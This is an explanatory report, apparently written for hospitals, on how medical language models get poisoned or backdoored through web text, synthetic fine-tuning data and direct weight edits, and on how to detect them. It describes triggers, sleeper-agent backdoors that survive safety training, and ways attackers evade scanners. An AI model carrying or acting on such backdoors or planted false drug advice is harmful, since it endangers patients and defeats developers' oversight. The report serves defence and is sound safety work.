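Training only on journals would also remove useful knowledge, because research papers accounted for only about a third of the typical documents explaining the abbreviations that doctors use in hospital notes. Patient forums supplied 56% of the documents in which "BM" meant breast milk. A model trained only on journals might know the pharmacology but misunderstand the patient. It makes more sense to keep the forums and apply a stricter check to any passage that recommends a treatment.

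**Quality filters and deduplication.** Developers already run software that removes spam, garbled pages and repeated text, but it doesn't check whether a document is true. In Graf's simulation, pages with planted comments passed the filters about as often as pages with genuine ones. Deduplication, which deletes repeated documents, had no effect on the planted text. A language model can word each false article differently, so there may be no duplicates to find.

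Some developers also have a model rewrite web text before training. Graf and colleagues found that rewriting removed gibberish but preserved about two-thirds of the false claims. They suggest treating comments separately from the page they appear on and flagging pages where anyone can post without an account. These measures would help against planted comments, but not against a website the attacker owns.

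A date cut-off for training text excludes later attacks, but it also leaves out later medical knowledge. C4, an older web collection that Jia and colleagues examined, contains nothing about COVID because its text predates the disease. An early cut-off would similarly exclude a new warning about a drug. Graf and colleagues propose a more selective approach, which is to compare copies of the same page from different dates and look more closely at any comments added in between.

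**Retraction checks.** Journals sometimes retract papers for fraud or serious error, and a developer can check training articles against a public list of retractions. This check removes the paper but not the blog posts and news stories that repeated its claims. It also misses forgeries that nobody has exposed, such as the fake papers on bixonimania before they were exposed. Journals do not usually retract an article only because better treatments exist. As TechSpot notes, PubMed still contains outdated treatments and tests, so a developer also needs current guidelines.

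None of these methods checks whether the medical claims are correct. For a short list of dangerous claims, a developer could follow Jia and colleagues and have a model sort the relevant documents into those that support each claim and those that reject it. Clinicians could then review the supporting documents, and should check the wording as well as the numbers.

Tian and Rizoiu trained models on passages about a false story from the Australian bushfires. Social media posts had claimed 183 arson arrests, but 183 was the number of people facing legal action, and police had charged 24 people over deliberately lit fires. When the passages gave the correct number, 24, but the false wording "arrests for arson", 58.3% of the models' answers still claimed arson arrests. When the passages gave the wrong number but the correct legal wording, none of the answers did. Similarly, an article could give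 the right warfarin dose but a false account of what causes bleeding, and checking only the dose would miss the error.

A developer who can do only some of this work should start with source records and searches for specific dangerous claims. Deduplication is worth doing for other reasons but offers little protection against poisoning.

### What a hospital can ask for

A hospital that buys or downloads a finished model can't run these checks unless the developer has published the training data. Some developers do, including Allen AI with its OLMo models, and Jia and colleagues used a public search tool to examine the OLMo training data. The invented hospital could search that data for documents that mention both warfarin and ibuprofen and count how many describe the combination as safe. Graf and colleagues point out that attackers can study the same data and filters. Still, being able to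 check the data probably helps a hospital more than secrecy would, since the web is open to attackers either way.

Most suppliers will not hand over the data, but they can answer specific questions about it. The hospital should ask which sources the medical text came from, how much of it came from pages where anyone can post, and how recent it is. It should also ask when the supplier last checked for retracted papers and whether that was before or after training. It can send a list of 20 dangerous claims about the drugs its chatbot covers and ask the supplier to search the training data for them. If the supplier cannot say where its text came from, it will not be able to trace a false answer to its source.

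Graf and colleagues warn that attackers may find it easier to flood the web in languages with less text online. A hospital that wants its chatbot to answer in such a language should ask separately about the training data in that language, because figures for the whole collection will mostly describe English text.

The contract should also require the supplier, if poison is found later, to tell its customers, name the affected topics and explain how it will repair the model. Further training on the correct facts may not be enough. Tian and Rizoiu taught models false capital cities in place of the true ones, then trained them on the correct answers. The models preferred the right capital in at least 96% of direct comparisons. But in a game that required them to use that knowledge, they picked the right city only 10.8% of the time, compared with 88.4% for models that had never learned the false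 facts. When the false statements had appeared alongside true ones, as they usually would on the web, the further training restored most of the ability. A supplier that claims to have corrected false information about a drug interaction should therefore show that the model gives safe advice in realistic patient cases, as well as the right answer to a direct question.

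## Checking synthetic conversations and other fine-tuning data

The invented hospital can inspect its 20,000 synthetic conversations, but not the web text used to train its base model. An attacker could edit the conversation file directly or poison the teacher model so that the conversations it generates contain false claims.

### From a poisoned teacher to a new chatbot

Suppose the teacher model describes ibuprofen as safe with warfarin because someone poisoned its training data. For that claim to reach the hospital's chatbot, several things have to happen in turn:

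1. The hospital's developers collect questions for the teacher to answer, from public datasets, real users or people they pay to write them.
2. Some of the questions touch the poisoned topic or, if the poison is a backdoor, contain the trigger.
3. The teacher gives the attacker's answer to those questions.
4. The false answers survive the clean-up of the file.
5. The developers train the chatbot on enough of them for it to learn the claim.

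An attacker usually can't choose the questions a poisoned model is asked. Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, tested how much that matters. They poisoned 2% of the examples used to fine-tune an 8-billion-parameter model, asked it clean questions and counted how many answers contained the attacker's content. Some of the poison changed what the model wrote about a politician, a mathematical constant or a technology company. The rest planted backdoors, such as one that made the model refuse ordinary requests.

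Most of these attacks worked well on the poisoned model itself, and several succeeded in nearly every attempt. But little of the poison spread to the synthetic samples. Liang and colleagues report that it appeared in less than 0.1% of them as they varied the poisoning rate. Their more detailed results include a worst case of 1.1%, which is still below the 2% they started with.

This is because people seldom ask about the poisoned topics. In three public datasets with more than 4.3 million questions in total, at most 0.24% of the questions in any one dataset touched on a topic targeted by an attack. Liang and colleagues argue that an attacker could not overcome this by adding more poisoned data, because the questions would still determine how often the topic came up, even if 40% of the teacher's training examples were false.

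### Why a medical dataset offers less protection

Liang and colleagues used general and mathematical questions, not a medical dataset. If 0.24% of the invented hospital's 20,000 questions touched on the target topic, there would be 48 such questions. A teacher model that gave the attacker's answer 80% of the time would produce about 38 poisoned conversations from them.

But the hospital is building a medication chatbot, so its developers will deliberately ask about common and dangerous drug combinations. If 5% of the questions concern painkillers and blood thinners, the same teacher would produce 800 false answers, or 4% of the file. The protection Liang and colleagues found probably fails when the attacker targets a subject the chatbot is meant to cover.

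It should hold better for a backdoor triggered by an odd phrase, since developers are unlikely to include that phrase in a question. But if the trigger is an age over 75, and one in ten of the invented patients is that old, 2,000 of the conversations will contain it.

A trigger may even be a style of writing, such as a dialect. In *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, Abbas, Awad and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned small models on a public dataset after adding a few model-written examples that paired questions in African American Vernacular English with toxic replies. At a poisoning rate of 1%, toxicity rose markedly for questions in that dialect but changed comparatively little for the same questions in standard English. The experiment was not medical, but it shows that a reviewer who searches only for strange words could miss a trigger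 that thousands of patients would set off.

### An attack designed to spread

Liang and colleagues then redesigned the poison so that the first model would repeat it even in answers to unrelated questions. The most effective version put the attacker's content into 62% to 88% of the synthetic samples, depending on the topic. A version that was harder to detect reached 14% to 58%. When the researchers trained five generations of models, each on the previous one's output, ordinary poison faded after the first generation, but the redesigned attack kept its success rate.

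These figures measure how often the attacker's words appeared, not how often a reader would be misled. In some of the published examples, the model stated the false value of the constant and then corrected it in the same sentence. In others, a remark about a politician appeared in a letter to an estate agent, where a human reader would notice it at once. A stray sentence about ibuprofen in a conversation about back pain would be much harder to notice.

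The redesign also often made the first model less likely to give the answer the attacker wanted when asked about the target directly. Mixing the old and new kinds of poison largely solved that problem for the backdoors.

Liang and colleagues tried a filter that measures how predictable each word is and flags text where predictability suddenly changes, as it may where someone has inserted a sentence that doesn't belong. It caught 87.2% of the poisoned samples when the insertion was crude, but only 29.2% when the attack included measures to hide it. They describe the defence as preliminary and acknowledge that it doesn't work against the more advanced versions of the attack.

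The filter also wrongly flagged 13.6% of clean samples. Most alarms in the tests were correct because about half the samples were poisoned. If 50 of 20,000 records were poisoned with the hidden version, the filter would catch about 15 of them and raise about 2,700 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 190 would be correct.

Other automatic filters have a similar problem with small amounts of poison. *TraceGuard* (2026), a study of filtering paired images and text, reports that its method found every poisoned example in one test where they made up 20% of the data. It also reports that its rules for deciding how much to remove can miss small numbers of poisoned examples or catch them only by discarding a lot of clean data.

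### What poisoned training did to medical advice

In *Exposing Vulnerabilities in Clinical LLMs Through Data Poisoning Attacks*, Das, Tariq and colleagues (2024) tested poisoned fine-tuning on BioGPT, a small biomedical model, with breast cancer notes from the Mayo Clinic. They used GPT-3.5 to write training answers that inserted chosen terms, for example recommending the drug mesna for pain when the correct answer was Tylenol. The poisoned models used the planted terms much more often than clean models did, but scored similarly on standard measures of fluency and coherence.

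Yang, Jin and colleagues (2025) ran the largest test so far on advice about individual patients, in *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models*. They used 1,200 discharge notes from MIMIC-III, a public database of anonymised records from critical care patients at a Boston hospital, with 1,000 for training and 200 for testing. GPT-4 condensed the notes to about a sixth of their length.

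The team set three tasks: recommending for or against a COVID-19 vaccine, prescribing medication and choosing diagnostic tests. For each note and task, a model wrote an ordinary answer and a harmful one. The harmful answers advised against the vaccine, prescribed ibuprofen with warfarin, or ordered a long list of unnecessary scans. The team then fine-tuned commercial and open models on either the ordinary or the harmful answers and gave them the 200 test notes without any malicious instructions.

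The table shows the share of test patients for whom each model made the recommendation, after clean and then after poisoned training.

| Model | COVID-19 vaccine | Dangerous drug pair | Ultrasound |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% → 20.4% | 0.5% → 60.2% | 49.5% → 97.0% |
| GPT-4 | 99.5% → 2.5% | 1.0% → 77.1% | 19.9% → 77.1% |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 100% → 12.9% | 5.5% → 94.5% | 36.3% → 100% |
| Llama-2 7B | 95.0% → 1.5% | 1.5% → 91.0% | 23.9% → 90.6% |
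| PMC-Llama 13B, a medical model | 88.6% → 2.5% | 1.5% → 74.1% | 23.9% → 84.6% |

GPT-4o went from prescribing the dangerous pair for 1 of 200 patients to prescribing it for about 120. The effect also appeared in 200 patient summaries from published case reports, which differ considerably from hospital notes. Larger models and medically specialised models were vulnerable too.

Comparing poisoned models with cleanly fine-tuned ones matters because clean fine-tuning alone greatly changed some models. Llama-2 70B recommended the vaccine for 8% of patients before fine-tuning, 87% after clean fine-tuning and 2.5% after poisoned fine-tuning. Comparing the poisoned model only with the original would have shown a modest difference.

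Ordinary quality checks would not have caught the poisoning. GPT-4o's biggest drop on MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, was from 81.9% to 78.9%, and the version trained to order needless scans scored slightly higher than its clean counterpart. Yang and colleagues also asked GPT-4 to tell clean answers from malicious ones and reported an accuracy below 1%. Guessing between two labels would be far more accurate, so the figure probably means that GPT-4 recognised almost none of the malicious answers. Either way, developers shouldn't rely on a single model to find poisoned examples in the training file.

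The main weakness of these results as a guide to real attacks is the dose. The headline figures appear to come from training sets in which every answer was harmful. An attacker who could replace a hospital's entire training file would not need to be subtle. (The study also attacked the models through prompts, compared their parameters and tried rewording the questions.)

### Does the number or the share of poisoned records matter?

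Yang and colleagues repeated the training with different proportions of harmful answers. The models gave harmful advice more often as the proportion rose. For CT scans and X-rays, the effect levelled off when about 75% of the answers were harmful, but for vaccines and ultrasound it kept growing past that point. The GPT models were somewhat more resistant than the Llama-2 models. The researchers concluded that poisoning a model on complex medical tasks takes a higher proportion of harmful answers than poisoning it on the general tasks in earlier studies.

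This is hard to reconcile with Abtahi and colleagues' claim that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care system, typically with success rates of 60% or more, regardless of how much data the system trains on. In Yang's training set of 1,000 notes, 75% is about 750 notes.

Good evidence supports the claim for one kind of attack. Souly and colleagues, who found that 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor during pretraining, ran a similar experiment on fine-tuning. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B to comply with dangerous requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. The number of poisoned examples largely determined whether the attack worked, even when they increased the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They found the same when they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service.

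The disagreement probably comes mostly from the trigger, which clean examples don't contradict. Yang's data had no trigger, so nothing distinguishes the notes with harmful answers from those with good ones. A model trained on similar patients, with the vaccine recommended for half and discouraged for the rest, learns to do some of each. Yang's training set was also small and fixed, so the number and share of poisoned notes rose together, and the curves can't show which mattered.

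Souly and colleagues tested only a narrow set of backdoors. Abtahi and colleagues apply the claim to health care in general, including medical imaging, and the evidence doesn't support that.

The success of an attack without a trigger probably depends on what share of the records on the same question are false, as Jia and colleagues found for disputed claims in web text. If 60 of the hospital's 20,000 conversations discuss ibuprofen with warfarin and an attacker plants 45 of them, the false ones make up 75% of the conversations on that question but 0.2% of the file. This is an inference from the two studies, and nobody has tested it on a medical dataset of that size. It suggests that a developer should count how many records address each dangerous question and add correct ones where there are few.

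### Traits that pass through unrelated text

The checks so far work only if the poison is visible to someone who knows what to look for. In 2025 researchers reported an exception, which they called subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the basic experiment. The researchers prompted a teacher model to be obsessed with cats and had it continue lists of numbers. They then fine-tuned a student model on the numbers alone. The student sometimes showed the same obsession, although the training data never mentioned cats.

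Expert reviewers could read all of those lists without finding anything wrong. But the effect occurs only if the teacher and student start from the same base model, according to the original work as summarised in *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026). The invented hospital can therefore greatly reduce this risk by using a teacher from a different model family than the chatbot it is training.

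Researchers disagree about how general the effect is. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes it to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains a small set of added parameters instead of the whole model. Clarke and colleagues saw a trait pass with full fine-tuning too, but in most of those runs it disappeared as training went on. Even if the effect occurs mainly with LoRA, it still matters to small developers, because LoRA is popular for costing less than full fine-tuning. Yang and colleagues used a version of LoRA for all their open models.

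These experiments mostly involved simple traits, such as a favourite animal or a language, and do not show that a teacher could pass on a specific false belief about warfarin through unrelated text. Still, they are a good reason to record which model wrote the data, even when the data look harmless. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso and colleagues, 2026) likewise found that training data can pass safety screening and still make a model misbehave.

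### Clean data can strengthen poison

Judging a batch of data on its own can also miss effects that appear only when it is combined with other data. Clarke and colleagues instructed a teacher model to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A student model trained on these lists never answered in German. When the researchers added 100,000 clean lists, written without the German instruction for users with other names or none, the student answered in German 72% of the time when a question mentioned Michael, and never when it did not.

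When the researchers trained the student on the 5,000 poisoned lists alone for the same number of steps, it still gave no German answers, so longer training wasn't the reason.

The proposed explanation is that the name and the number task always appear together in the poisoned lists, so training on those lists alone gives the model no reason to connect German with the name rather than the task. The clean lists contain the same task without the name or any influence from German, which rules out the task as the cause and leaves the name.

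Clarke and colleagues express this in a simple formula. With *p* poisoned and *n* clean examples, the share of the trait that reaches the student is

L = 1 / (1 + c/p + c/(a + q × n))

Here *q* ranges from 0, for clean data unrelated to the poisoned task, to 1, for clean data of the same kind. The constants *a* and *c* represent how strongly training resists linking the trait to the task and to the trigger. With the researchers' illustrative values of 50 and 1,500, the formula gives 3% for 5,000 poisoned examples alone and 76% after adding 100,000 clean ones of the same kind. With only 50 poisoned examples, the result never exceeds about 3%, however much clean data the developer adds.

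In the experiments, one model needed about 500 poisoned examples and another needed a few thousand. This is further evidence that a few hundred are not always enough, even with a trigger.

The effect can also occur without subliminal learning. In another experiment, the poisoned examples were 600 outdated bird names given to Michael, taken directly from a 19th-century book. Adding 20,000 bird names still in use raised the share of answers to Michael written as if in the 19th century from 8% to 72%. Using a different teacher model would therefore not prevent every case of this kind.

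This evidence comes from two small language models and an image classifier, using data that researchers built for the experiments, and other studies have found that clean data weaken the effect of poisoned data or make no difference. The finding still matters for a hospital that combines conversations from several sources. If one model wrote all the conversations about children and another wrote the rest, a fault in the first model might appear only in the chatbot's answers about children. The clean conversations about adults could strengthen the link between the fault and questions about children.

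### How much a manual check can find

Suppose 50 of the hospital's 20,000 conversations are poisoned, about as many as touched on the target topic in the example based on Liang's figures. A pharmacist reads 300 of the 20,000, chosen at random, which takes 10 hours at two minutes each.

Each poisoned conversation has a 98.5% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance that all 50 are left out is 0.985^50, or about 47%. The sample therefore has a 53% chance of including at least one, but the pharmacist also has to recognise it. If the pharmacist recognises half of the poisoned conversations they read, the chance of detecting at least one falls to 31%, and the hospital would more likely than not approve the file.

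The alternative is to read every conversation about high-risk drugs, such as blood thinners, insulin and opioids. Suppose there are 1,200 of these, including all 50 poisoned ones.

| Check | Time | Chance of at least one detection | Poisoned records recognised, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 at random | 10 hours | 31% | 0.4 |
| 1,200 at random | 40 hours | 78% | 1.5 |
| All 1,200 on high-risk drugs | 40 hours | Over 99.9% | 25 |

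In the same 40 hours, the targeted review is almost certain to find false answers, and it finds far more of them. The number matters because a pharmacist may reasonably attribute one false answer to an ordinary mistake by the teacher model, but 25 answers with the same error about the same drug warrant an investigation.

The result assumes that the attacker chose a drug on the hospital's list. If the poisoned records concern vaccines instead, the targeted review will find none of them, so the hospital should also read 300 of the remaining conversations, chosen at random. The result also assumes that missing one poisoned record doesn't make a reviewer more likely to miss another. But the harmful answers in Yang's study came with plausible medical reasons, and a reviewer who is convinced by such a reason once may be convinced every time. Reviewers should therefore look up the recommendation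 in a reference source instead of judging whether the answer sounds right.

### A procedure for the hospital

Before generating any conversations, developers should arrange to save the following for each record: the name and exact version of the teacher model, the date, the instructions, the question and the name of anyone who later edited the answer. They can then use the saved questions to count how often a dangerous topic comes up. They can also put the same questions to a model from another supplier and review any answers that conflict. Abtahi and colleagues propose a similar comparison between models for clinical systems in use, though they acknowledge that nobody has validated it.

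For data from real people, such as clinicians' corrections or visit notes, developers can record who supplied each item and when. This would help trace an insider's edits, but it would not expose people who pose as patients and follow a script, because the visits would be real and clinicians would write the notes as usual.

Developers should keep each batch in its own file, with one teacher model and one set of questions per batch, and combine the batches only after checking them. They should also calculate a checksum (a short code that changes if anyone alters the contents) for each file, and record where the data came from in a separate log. Clarke and colleagues suggest removing templates and tags that appear in only one source's data, because these could become triggers.

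The next step is to compare the medical claims with a reference. Software can list every pair of drugs in a conversation, look each pair up in an interaction database and flag any answer that calls a dangerous combination safe. This is quick and covers all 20,000 records, but it misses harmful advice that contains no false facts, such as advice against a vaccine that mentions only real side effects.

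For each batch, developers can calculate how often the answers recommend each vaccine, drug and scan for similar patients. If one batch recommends a vaccine to 95% of eligible patients and another recommends it to 60%, someone should find out why, even if each answer looks defensible on its own.

When a batch still looks suspicious, developers can train one version of the chatbot with it and one without it. Both versions need all the other data, because Clarke's results show that poison may have no effect until it is mixed with clean records. In the second version, clean conversations of the same kind should replace the batch, so that both versions receive the same amount of training. The developers should repeat each training run a few times, since results vary by chance.

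Both versions then answer the same test questions. Some should cover the suspected topic, and others should be reworded questions from the suspect batch, because a trigger in the batch is likely to be in its questions. A change as large as those in Yang's study would be obvious with 200 test patients. A rise in dangerous answers from two to eight in 200 could be chance, and the developers would need more test patients to tell.

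If the batch turns out to cause harm, the hospital should delete it and fine-tune again from the original base model. Further training of the poisoned model on clean data may not help. In *Thought-Transfer* (2026), an experiment with models that write out their reasoning, an attack succeeded 81% of the time before such training and 80% afterwards.

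## Testing a finished model for hidden tampering before release

Checking the 20,000 conversations can't reveal whether someone poisoned the base model before the invented hospital downloaded it, so the hospital also has to test the finished chatbot. Developers usually start with medical exam questions, but a poisoned model can pass those.

### Examination scores

Yang and colleagues tested their clean and poisoned versions of GPT-4o on three public sets of medical questions. The table shows the percentage of questions each version answered correctly, with the clean version first.

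| Training task | MedQA | MedMCQA | PubMedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| COVID-19 vaccine | 81.93 → 78.87 | 73.58 → 69.88 | 64.30 → 62.30 |
| Medication | 80.83 → 80.20 | 73.06 → 71.72 | 67.70 → 61.20 |
| Diagnostic tests | 80.20 → 81.46 | 72.36 → 72.70 | 61.60 → 64.30 |

The poisoned medication model answered only eight fewer of the 1,273 MedQA questions correctly than the clean model did, but it prescribed ibuprofen with warfarin to about 60% of test patients.

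The medication model lost 6.5 points on PubMedQA and the vaccine model lost 3.7 on MedMCQA. Both drops are at least about three times the standard error of the difference, so Yang and colleagues are not quite right to describe the scores as being at the same level. But a hospital that buys a finished model has no clean counterpart to compare it with. A PubMedQA score of 61.2% would not look suspicious, since one of the clean models scored 61.6%.

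The models that Alber and colleagues poisoned during pretraining also matched clean ones on such tests. Hughes, Xing and colleagues, in *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, describe a similar pattern in a few hundred backdoored models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. Scores on three general tests mostly stayed close to those of clean models. Scores on a fourth, TruthfulQA, differed by −7.5 to +10 points, so neither a low nor a high score would identify a poisoned model.

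Goh and colleagues recommend harder tests that require clinical reasoning over several steps, such as OpenAI's HealthBench and Stanford's MedHELM. They argue that manipulated logic is more likely to show when a model writes a treatment plan than when it picks an answer from a list. That seems plausible for a false belief that affects many answers, but they cite no experiment in which such a test exposed a poisoned model. These tests also won't detect a backdoor if its trigger never appears in them.

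### False facts written directly into a model

An attacker can also change a model's parameters, or weights, without touching any training data. The best-known medical demonstration is *Medical large language models are susceptible to targeted misinformation attacks* (Han, Nebelung and colleagues, 2024). Language models store many facts as associations between a subject, such as a drug, and information about it. The researchers replaced a chosen association with a false one by editing a single layer, about 1.1% of the weights.

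Researchers tested the editing method on 1,025 biomedical facts. After the edits, the models became much more likely to complete a sentence with the false statement, even when the researchers reworded the sentence. In several contexts, one model described nitroprusside, which lowers blood pressure, as a treatment for high blood sugar.

Han and colleagues found no change in general performance, but they measured it by perplexity, an average of how well a model predicts ordinary text. One false fact about one drug would hardly affect it. In a separate test, they edited Llama-3 8B with false statements linked to 1,048 questions from the US medical licensing examination. The model changed its answer to only 36% of the questions, so even an examination written around the planted facts would have missed many of the edits.

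These models are old, and later work has made such tampering both smaller and easier to trace. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, reports a backdoor that changed about 0.0002% of a model's 2.8 billion parameters. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) describes a method that identifies an inserted false fact from the edited weights alone and restores the original answers with high accuracy.

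*Benchmarking Safety Risks of Knowledge-Intensive Reasoning under Malicious Knowledge Editing* (2026) is less optimistic. Its detector identified edits to an older model, GPT2-XL, with high accuracy, but the paper concludes that detection does not generalise well and that edits are hard to undo without the original weights. A hospital can usually download a clean copy of the model instead of repairing a bad one, so it doesn't need to settle this disagreement.

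If the original publisher is trustworthy, the hospital can also detect edits made after publication by comparing its file's checksum with the publisher's.

### Comparing weights with a clean model

A checksum is less useful when a supplier has fine-tuned the model, because fine-tuning legitimately changes the file. Yang and colleagues looked for signs of poisoning in the size of the changes. In their Llama-3.3 70B models, LoRA added two small matrices of weights, A and B, to each adapted layer. The researchers measured the L∞ norm, or largest absolute value, of the added weights.

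The norms were higher when half of the training answers were harmful than when none were, and higher still when all of them were. The increase was clearer in the B matrices than in the A matrices. The norms probably rose because pushing a model away from its usual answers requires larger changes. The experiment doesn't show whether a few dozen poisoned records among 20,000 would raise the norms detectably.

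Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the measurement means little without a clean model for comparison, because nobody knows in advance how large the weights should be. The clean model must also have been trained in a similar way. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, found that differences in training settings alone could make clean models look backdoored. An uncorrected comparison flagged two of six clean models, and scaling all the weight changes to the same overall size removed both false alarms. Yang's method can't use this correction because it relies on overall size, so a large norm might only mean that the supplier trained the model harder.

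Yang and colleagues also tried to repair the poisoned model by shrinking its added weights. They replaced each weight *x* with

x × (1 − αe^(−x))

and tried values of α from 0.002 to 0.016. The results were uneven. The attack success rate for unnecessary X-rays fell from 100% to 72%, the best result of any task, and the repair did less for the tasks that were easier to attack. For weights close to zero, the formula as printed removes less than 2% of the value, so it is surprising that it had such a large effect, and someone should repeat the experiment. Even if the result holds, a model that still gives the attacker's answer 72% of the time is not fit for release.

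### Backdoor scanners

Several scanners published in 2026 search for a backdoor without knowing its trigger. The one with the best published results comes from Microsoft. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that poisoned them. Their scanner uses this in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets it write. It does this 510 times with different settings for choosing words, and a backdoored model often reproduces poisoned examples, including the trigger.
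2. It collects the fragments of text that recur most often in these outputs.
3. It puts each fragment in front of ordinary prompts. A trigger tends to make the output more predictable and very different from the usual answer, and the model processes it almost separately from the rest of the prompt.
4. It ranks the fragments by how strongly they show these signs.

The scanner needs to find only part of the trigger. In the smallest model tested, a single token from a longer trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

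Khilar's scanner checks a fine-tuned model for hidden triggers without running it. It calculates how strongly the changes made in fine-tuning act on each token in the vocabulary, then compares the result with what is normal for clean models. In one test the trigger was "Quartz ledger:", and the scanner ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens.

Tanveer combines weight comparison, a search for triggers and an inspection of the model's output. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) describes a method for users who can only send questions to the model. They repeatedly feed the model's output back to it and check whether a backdoor appears.

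| Scanner | Access needed | Detection | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bullwinkel and colleagues | Model files | 36 of 41 models with a fixed malicious output | 0 of 13 clean models |
| Khilar | Model files, the base model and about five clean fine-tuned versions | 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors | 0 of 6 clean models, after correcting for size |
| Tanveer | Model files; a clean reference helps but is optional | 4 of 5 backdoored models | None of 17 clean models rated "backdoored", but all 17 rated "suspicious" |
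| *Output-to-Input Loops* | Questions and answers only | A trigger in 2.16% of rounds | 2 in 1,185 rounds on clean models |

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), which contains the figures for Microsoft's scanner, also reports a harder test in which the backdoor made models write insecure code instead of a fixed sentence. The scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of six models.

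The samples are small. The scanner raised no false alarms in 13 clean models, but its true false-alarm rate could still be about 20%. Tanveer's "suspicious" rating doesn't help a hospital choose a model, because rejecting every suspicious file would have meant rejecting all 22. Tanveer also developed the scanner on these files, so it may do worse on new ones.

The loop method's detection and false-alarm rates are per round, so running more rounds raises the chance of both. If every round had a 2.16% chance of exposing a backdoor, about 140 rounds would give a 95% chance of finding one. The same number of rounds would produce at least one false alarm in roughly a fifth of clean models. In practice the rates varied between models, and the two false alarms observed both came from Llama-3.2.

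Most of these experiments used a fixed phrase as the trigger, and many used a fixed reply. A medical backdoor might instead activate for any patient over 75 and word its advice differently each time. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) says that the company's scanner works best on fixed replies, may miss other kinds of backdoor and cannot test a model that is available only through an online service. Khilar's scanner discards candidate triggers made of digits, so it would not report "75".

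*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea behind Microsoft's scanner on a backdoor triggered by obsessive talk about Harry Potter. Only one of 512 sampled outputs was related to the backdoor, which suggests that a backdoor tied to a topic leaks much less than one tied to a phrase. The test used free writing and not the full scanner, so it doesn't establish that the scanner would fail.

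Methods that read only the weights also have trouble with larger models. Khilar's scanner found the 14 backdoors in two models with roughly 360 million parameters each. Khilar cites earlier work in which weight-based detection was perfect at 1.5 billion parameters but scored 0.65 at 7 billion, where guessing would score 0.5. An attacker who knows Khilar's formula can also train a model to defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

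Hughes and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants, because every model has countless harmless behaviours that resemble one, such as answering in Spanish when a message starts with "Respond Spanish:". Bullwinkel and colleagues' results suggest that this claim is too strong for backdoors with a fixed reply. Even when they knew the attacker's aim, Hughes and colleagues recovered 42% of the triggers with their best method and none with two others. Still, a hospital has an advantage here, because its list of attack paths already includes the harms it fears most.

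A much simpler check is to reword each question and see whether the answer changes. When Yang and colleagues tried this on models poisoned by fine-tuning, the attack success rate fell by an average of 43 percentage points for GPT-4o and 17 for Llama-3.3 70B. An attacker can weaken the check by including reworded questions in the poisoned training data. After such training, rewording reduced GPT-4o's rate by only 10 points and did not reduce Llama's.

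### Safety training does not reliably remove a backdoor

Further training may not remove a backdoor that a hospital can't find. In 2024, Anthropic researchers tested this on "sleeper agents", models with deliberately planted backdoors. Goh and colleagues report that the backdoors could survive all three main methods for making models safe, which are training on good examples, on human feedback and on attempted attacks. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that training on attempted attacks made the backdoors harder to detect.

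*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes a more specialised training method that disturbs the model's internal activity. In the tested models, it improved the removal of hidden tampering without knowledge of the trigger. But a hospital that doesn't know the trigger can't easily confirm that the removal worked.

### How many test questions are enough?

Suppose 1 in every 1,000 test questions contains the trigger. The chance that *n* questions, drawn independently, all lack it is 0.999^n. For a 95% chance of including it at least once, the hospital needs

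n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,995

or about 3,000 questions. Dividing 3 by the trigger's frequency gives nearly the same answer for any rare trigger.

Including the trigger once may not be enough, because a backdoor doesn't always work. If it works 80% of the time, the hospital must ask about 3,750 questions to have a 95% chance of getting at least one harmful answer, and the reviewer still has to recognise that answer as harmful.

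Test questions won't expose a backdoor unless at least one of them contains the trigger. For example, a million questions about adults won't expose a backdoor triggered only by questions about children.

The hospital can do better by choosing the questions deliberately. It could take 20 questions about dangerous drug combinations, write a version of each for 30 patient features, such as an age group, pregnancy or kidney disease, and word every version in five ways. This also comes to 3,000 questions, but each feature now appears in 100 of them. If a backdoor responds to one drug combination in one kind of patient and works 80% of the time, the chance that all five relevant answers look normal is 0.2^5, or about 0.03%. This assumes the five answers are independent, which they may not be.

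These questions would still miss an invented phrase that no tester would think to include. Scanners are best at finding that kind of trigger, so the hospital should use both.

### An acceptance procedure

Goh and colleagues propose that a model pass a series of checks before clinical use. Developers first document where the training data came from, and the hospital's IT security team verifies the documents. The security team then checks the model's origin and tests it for backdoors, while a clinical governance committee oversees the evaluation of its medical performance. The proposal is an untested conceptual framework, and Goh and colleagues say it needs validation in real health care settings.

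Goh and colleagues' recommendation that the security team evaluate the model against "backdoor-specific benchmarks" is hard to carry out as written. They cite BackdoorLLM, a framework for comparing attacks and defences on models with known backdoors, but it doesn't provide a pass mark for an unknown model. The invented hospital would therefore have to run a scanner and write its own test questions.

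The security team should first download the model from the publisher's own account, check the digital signature and compare the checksum with one obtained through a separate, trusted channel. Tanveer points out that a checksum supplied with a malicious file does not prove that the model is safe. A valid signature identifies the source, but the source may have published a poisoned model. The team should also scan the file for malware before opening it. Microsoft warns that just loading a tampered model can run hidden code on the computer. If a supplier has altered the model, the hospital needs a list of every change.

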